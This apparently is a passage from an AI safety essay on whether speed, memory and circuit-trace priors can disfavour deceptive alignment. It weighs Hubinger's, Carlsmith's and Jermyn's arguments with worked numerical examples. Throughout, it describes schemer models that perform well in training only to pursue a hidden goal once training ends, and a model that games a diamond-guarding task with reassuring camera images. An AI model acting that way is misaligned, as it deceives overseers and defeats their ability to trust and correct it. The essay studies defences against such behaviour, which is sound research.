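A charge on time helps less if the best honest program is a simulation of our whole universe. Simulating another universe that simulates ours might take 1,000 times as long, which adds only ten bits under S_Kt. A logarithmic charge therefore works best when some honest program is much faster than any simulation of a world.

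A review published with the essay argues that the problem doesn't require a literal simulation. A capable predictor could reason about what simple universes tend to contain, conclude that one of them is probably simulating it, and act accordingly. The reviewer thinks this could affect speed priors and neural networks too, which seems right because such reasoning might take far fewer steps than running a universe.

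### Charging for memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that plans with a model of its world and gives less weight to models that use more memory. This penalty is meant to guard against models that predict accurately but give the agent a reason to seek influence outside its task. The proof assumes that any such model needs more memory than the true one, because modelling a larger system takes more memory. Under that assumption, if the penalty is severe enough, the agent probably settles on a model that gives it no such reason.

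The paper looks for evidence for the assumption in agents that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. Their memory use rose with the size of the environment. This gives some support to the general idea, but those environments are tiny compared with a world that contains a civilisation.

A charge on memory depends on how large the simulated world is, not how long it runs. At a billionth of a bit per memory cell, a world of 10^30 cells adds 10^21 bits to a program's penalty, while a local model of 10^12 cells adds 1,000. However, the charge would barely affect a program that reasons for a very long time in a small memory.

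### Working out why to comply

A trained model might also have a goal unrelated to its task, and do the task well in training only because it has worked out that this will let it pursue the goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls such models schemers.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger gives the basic case for using a speed prior against them. An honest model only has to work out how to do the task. A deceptive model also has to work out that doing the task is in its interest. A fuller argument from April 2022 compares three designs with the same knowledge and planning ability:

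- The honest model stores a description of what the task rewards and pursues that.
- The slow deceiver stores only a simple goal of its own. On every run it works out what the task rewards and why it should comply.
- The fast deceiver stores its own goal, a description of what the task rewards, and a test for whether training is over.

The fast deceiver is longer than the honest model and slightly slower, because it has to run the test. Any prior that penalizes both length and time therefore ranks it lower. The slow deceiver is also slower than the honest model, but it may be shorter if its own goal is simpler than the task's. Which of the two ranks higher then depends on the exchange rate between length and time. On this argument, the honest model should rank higher at most reasonable rates, because storing a useful fact usually adds less to the penalty than deriving it again on every run.

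A penalty on running time doesn't help with a model that has learned the wrong goal. For instance, a model trained to guard a diamond might have learned to produce reassuring camera images instead. It has no second goal to hide, so it needs no extra reasoning that the penalty would discourage. The argument for the penalty also assumes that a model's goal is separate from its planning ability. A commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce this separation. The reply was that deception would take even more time in a model where the two are mixed together, but nobody has measured this extra time in a real network. Even if the prior ranks the honest model higher, training may reach a deceptive one first and stay there.

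### When the model can store its conclusion

Apart from the problem of inner search, Hubinger has two replies. A model with memory can store the conclusion that it should comply, and then it only has to spend time looking this up. And if the prior also penalizes description length, it is hard to know whether the honest model saves enough time to offset its extra length.

An invented example shows both effects. Apart from the code that the two models share, the honest model needs 400 bits to describe the task, and the deceptive model needs 80 bits for its goal and reasoning code. Doing the task takes 10,000 steps, and the deceptive model uses another 2,000 on each run to work out that it should comply. If the charge is linear in average running time, the honest model has the lower total penalty at rates above 320/2,000, or 0.16 bits per step. If describing the task took 4,000 bits instead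 of 400, the rate would have to exceed 1.96 bits per step.

Now give the deceptive model a memory that lasts between runs and that the prior doesn't count. With 20 more bits of code, it derives the conclusion once and afterwards reads it in 20 steps. Over 1,000 runs, the average extra time is

(2,000 + 999 × 20)/1,000 = about 22 steps

Caching has removed about 99 per cent of the extra running time. The honest model now needs a rate above 300/22, or about 13.6 bits per step, 85 times the previous threshold.

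The result changes if the model stores its conclusion in its weights. Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion may take the same kind of space as a stored goal. If the deceptive model must store the whole 400-bit description of the task, it becomes longer than the honest model. It could instead store a 60-bit reminder to do whatever training rewards, and use 500 steps per run to work out what that is.

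| Where the model keeps its conclusion | Length in bits | Extra steps per run | Rates at which the honest model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80 | 2,000 | Above 0.16 |
| In memory that the prior doesn't count | 100 | 22 | Above 13.6 |
| In the weights, as a short reminder | 140 | 500 | Above 0.52 |
| In the weights, in full | 480 | 20 | All |

Carlsmith suggests that in the last case, training might keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. In the example, removing the 80 bits for the goal and its reasoning would leave the honest model.

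All these rates are for a linear charge. Under S_Kt, raising the running time from 10,000 steps to 12,000 adds only 0.26 bits, so the deceptive model keeps almost all of its 320-bit lead even without caching. The same charge could outweigh a simulated universe's advantage, but it has little effect here because the extra work lengthens each run by only a fifth.

A hard limit on time can also fail to penalize the deceptive model's extra work. One way to impose a limit is to run a network in rounds and slowly raise the number of rounds until it performs well enough. Two rounds of 5,000 steps are enough for the honest model but not the deceptive one, while two rounds of 6,000 are enough for both. The limit also leaves time for extra reasoning on every input easier than the hardest, whereas a penalty on average time would still count that reasoning.

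### A simpler goal against extra reasoning

Carlsmith tries to compare the extra computation that pretending takes with the parameters that a simpler goal saves in a large network. He imagines one with 1,000 layers that can take somewhat fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to comply takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He estimates that storing a concept such as honesty as a goal would take at most a millionth of a trillion parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. He would find it strange if the smaller percentage mattered more, so he guesses that the penalty for the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

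Comparing the percentages isn't enough, because the result also depends on how many bits of program length each unit of running time counts for. At two bits per parameter, saving a millionth of a trillion parameters saves two million bits. Ten steps outweigh that only if each adds a penalty of more than 200,000 bits. If time is counted in multiplications instead, 0.1 per cent of the network's work is about a billion operations, and a penalty of 0.002 bits for each would be enough. Carlsmith's other rough estimates put the simpler goal's saving at only about 100 parameters, which would lower both rates by a factor of 10,000. Without a reason to choose one of these rates, it is hard to say whether the time penalty or the saving in length is larger.

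Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy, and notes that it may not apply to models that have memory or do several kinds of reasoning in parallel. He adds that a schemer has to spend time judging when to stop complying, as well as deciding to comply. Under close monitoring, this could take a lot of repeated checking that it can't simply cache. But he thinks the extra running time and the gain in simplicity could both be too small to matter. Stopping training a little earlier, or giving a model more room to write out its reasoning, might have a larger effect.

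### Penalising gates that never change

In 2022, Adam Jermyn proposed a different kind of penalty, called a training trace prior, which is based on the outputs of a circuit's gates on training examples. The one-gate version penalises any gate whose output never changes, because a circuit that later stops complying might, in the simplest case, rely on a gate that outputs 0 throughout training and 1 afterwards.

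A speed prior on circuit depth also removes some constant gates, but only if they lie on the longest path. Suppose a circuit of depth 10 contains a side calculation of depth 9 that always gives the same result. The trace prior favours replacing that calculation with a constant, but the depth prior doesn't, because the replacement wouldn't make the circuit shallower. A depth prior does favour lookup tables over long calculations, while a trace prior allows circuits of any depth. For the colliding spheres of section 3, both priors would drop the checks on pairs that never interact in training.

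These priors may also differ in the inner searches they select. A fast search tends to try simple programs first. The trace prior puts such a search at a disadvantage, because simple candidates leave some of the wires that carry their code unused and therefore constant. Jermyn suspects that the trace prior would instead favour a search over more complex programs. He thinks this is slightly safer, though complex programs may also have bad aims.

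The one-gate penalty would also remove some safeguards. The sorting program in section 4 checks that each list has at most 1,000 items before it calls a verified routine. If no training list exceeds that limit, the gate that reports a list as too long never changes, so the prior penalises it just as it would a gate for deception. The designer would have to include long lists in training to keep the check.

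Looking at gates one at a time can miss states that involve several gates. For example, two gates may each switch on and off during training but never be on together. The multi-gate version therefore favours circuits in which groups of gates take on more of their possible joint states. With N training examples, one can estimate joint behaviour for groups of up to about log₂ N gates, so 1,024 examples allow groups of up to about ten.

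Jermyn doubts that this solves the problem, because the number of groups grows too fast with their size. A circuit of 1,000 gates has about 166 million groups of three and 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten. In practice, only small groups could be checked, and a condition could involve more gates than the largest of them. The penalty also applies to useful redundancy. If a circuit does the same calculation twice, the copies always agree, so the joint states in which they disagree never occur. Removing such copies could make the circuit harder to read and modify.

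He also considered mapping the state of the whole circuit to a point in a low-dimensional space, and favouring circuits that visit more of that space. This would take much less computation and could ignore redundant copies. But the map might also leave out a part of the circuit's state because it never occurred in training, and the prior is meant to expose that part.

### Mazes with fire escapes

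A proposal from late 2022 used mazes to explore whether training tasks could lead a model to favour fast solutions even in its inner searches. Each maze has fire-escape doors that open onto tunnels leading out, but leaving by a tunnel always takes longer than solving the maze. The rule "go through the door and walk straight" is simpler than a rule for solving the maze, so simplicity favours the tunnel while speed favours solving the maze.

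Suppose the door rule takes 10 bits and 200 steps, and the maze rule takes 25 bits and 120 steps. A linear charge selects the maze rule at rates above 15/80, or about 0.19 bits per step. S_Kt selects the door rule, because its 80 extra steps add only 0.7 bits to its charge.

The maze example also shows why a model's behaviour in training may not reveal its reasons. One model might avoid the doors because it understands what they are for. Another might have learned to avoid red doors with the word "exit", and would go through a yellow one. A third might solve every maze only because it expects training to reward this, and stop once training ends.

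The proposal was to mix complete mazes with mazes that have part of the route already marked. The model would learn quick methods for the short stretches that remained, and might then combine them on a complete maze instead of searching for a program. The proposal itself presents this as a failed approach. Some tasks don't divide into parts, and a model could use the quick methods on partly marked mazes while still searching on complete ones. It might also have no quick method for an unfamiliar kind of maze.

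A companion proposal would apply the time penalty only to the last program that an inner search tries. To find where that program starts, the trainer would repeatedly retrain copies of the model with different time limits. If the last program took 1,000 steps, each penalty calculation would require about 11 extra training runs, which is far too much computation for a large model.

These were thought experiments, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether penalties on computation or answer length change which of these strategies a model learns. Researchers could test this with mazes in which a simple, slow rule and a longer, fast one earn the same reward. They could vary the penalty on running time, with and without memory between runs, and then use new mazes to see which rule the model had learned.
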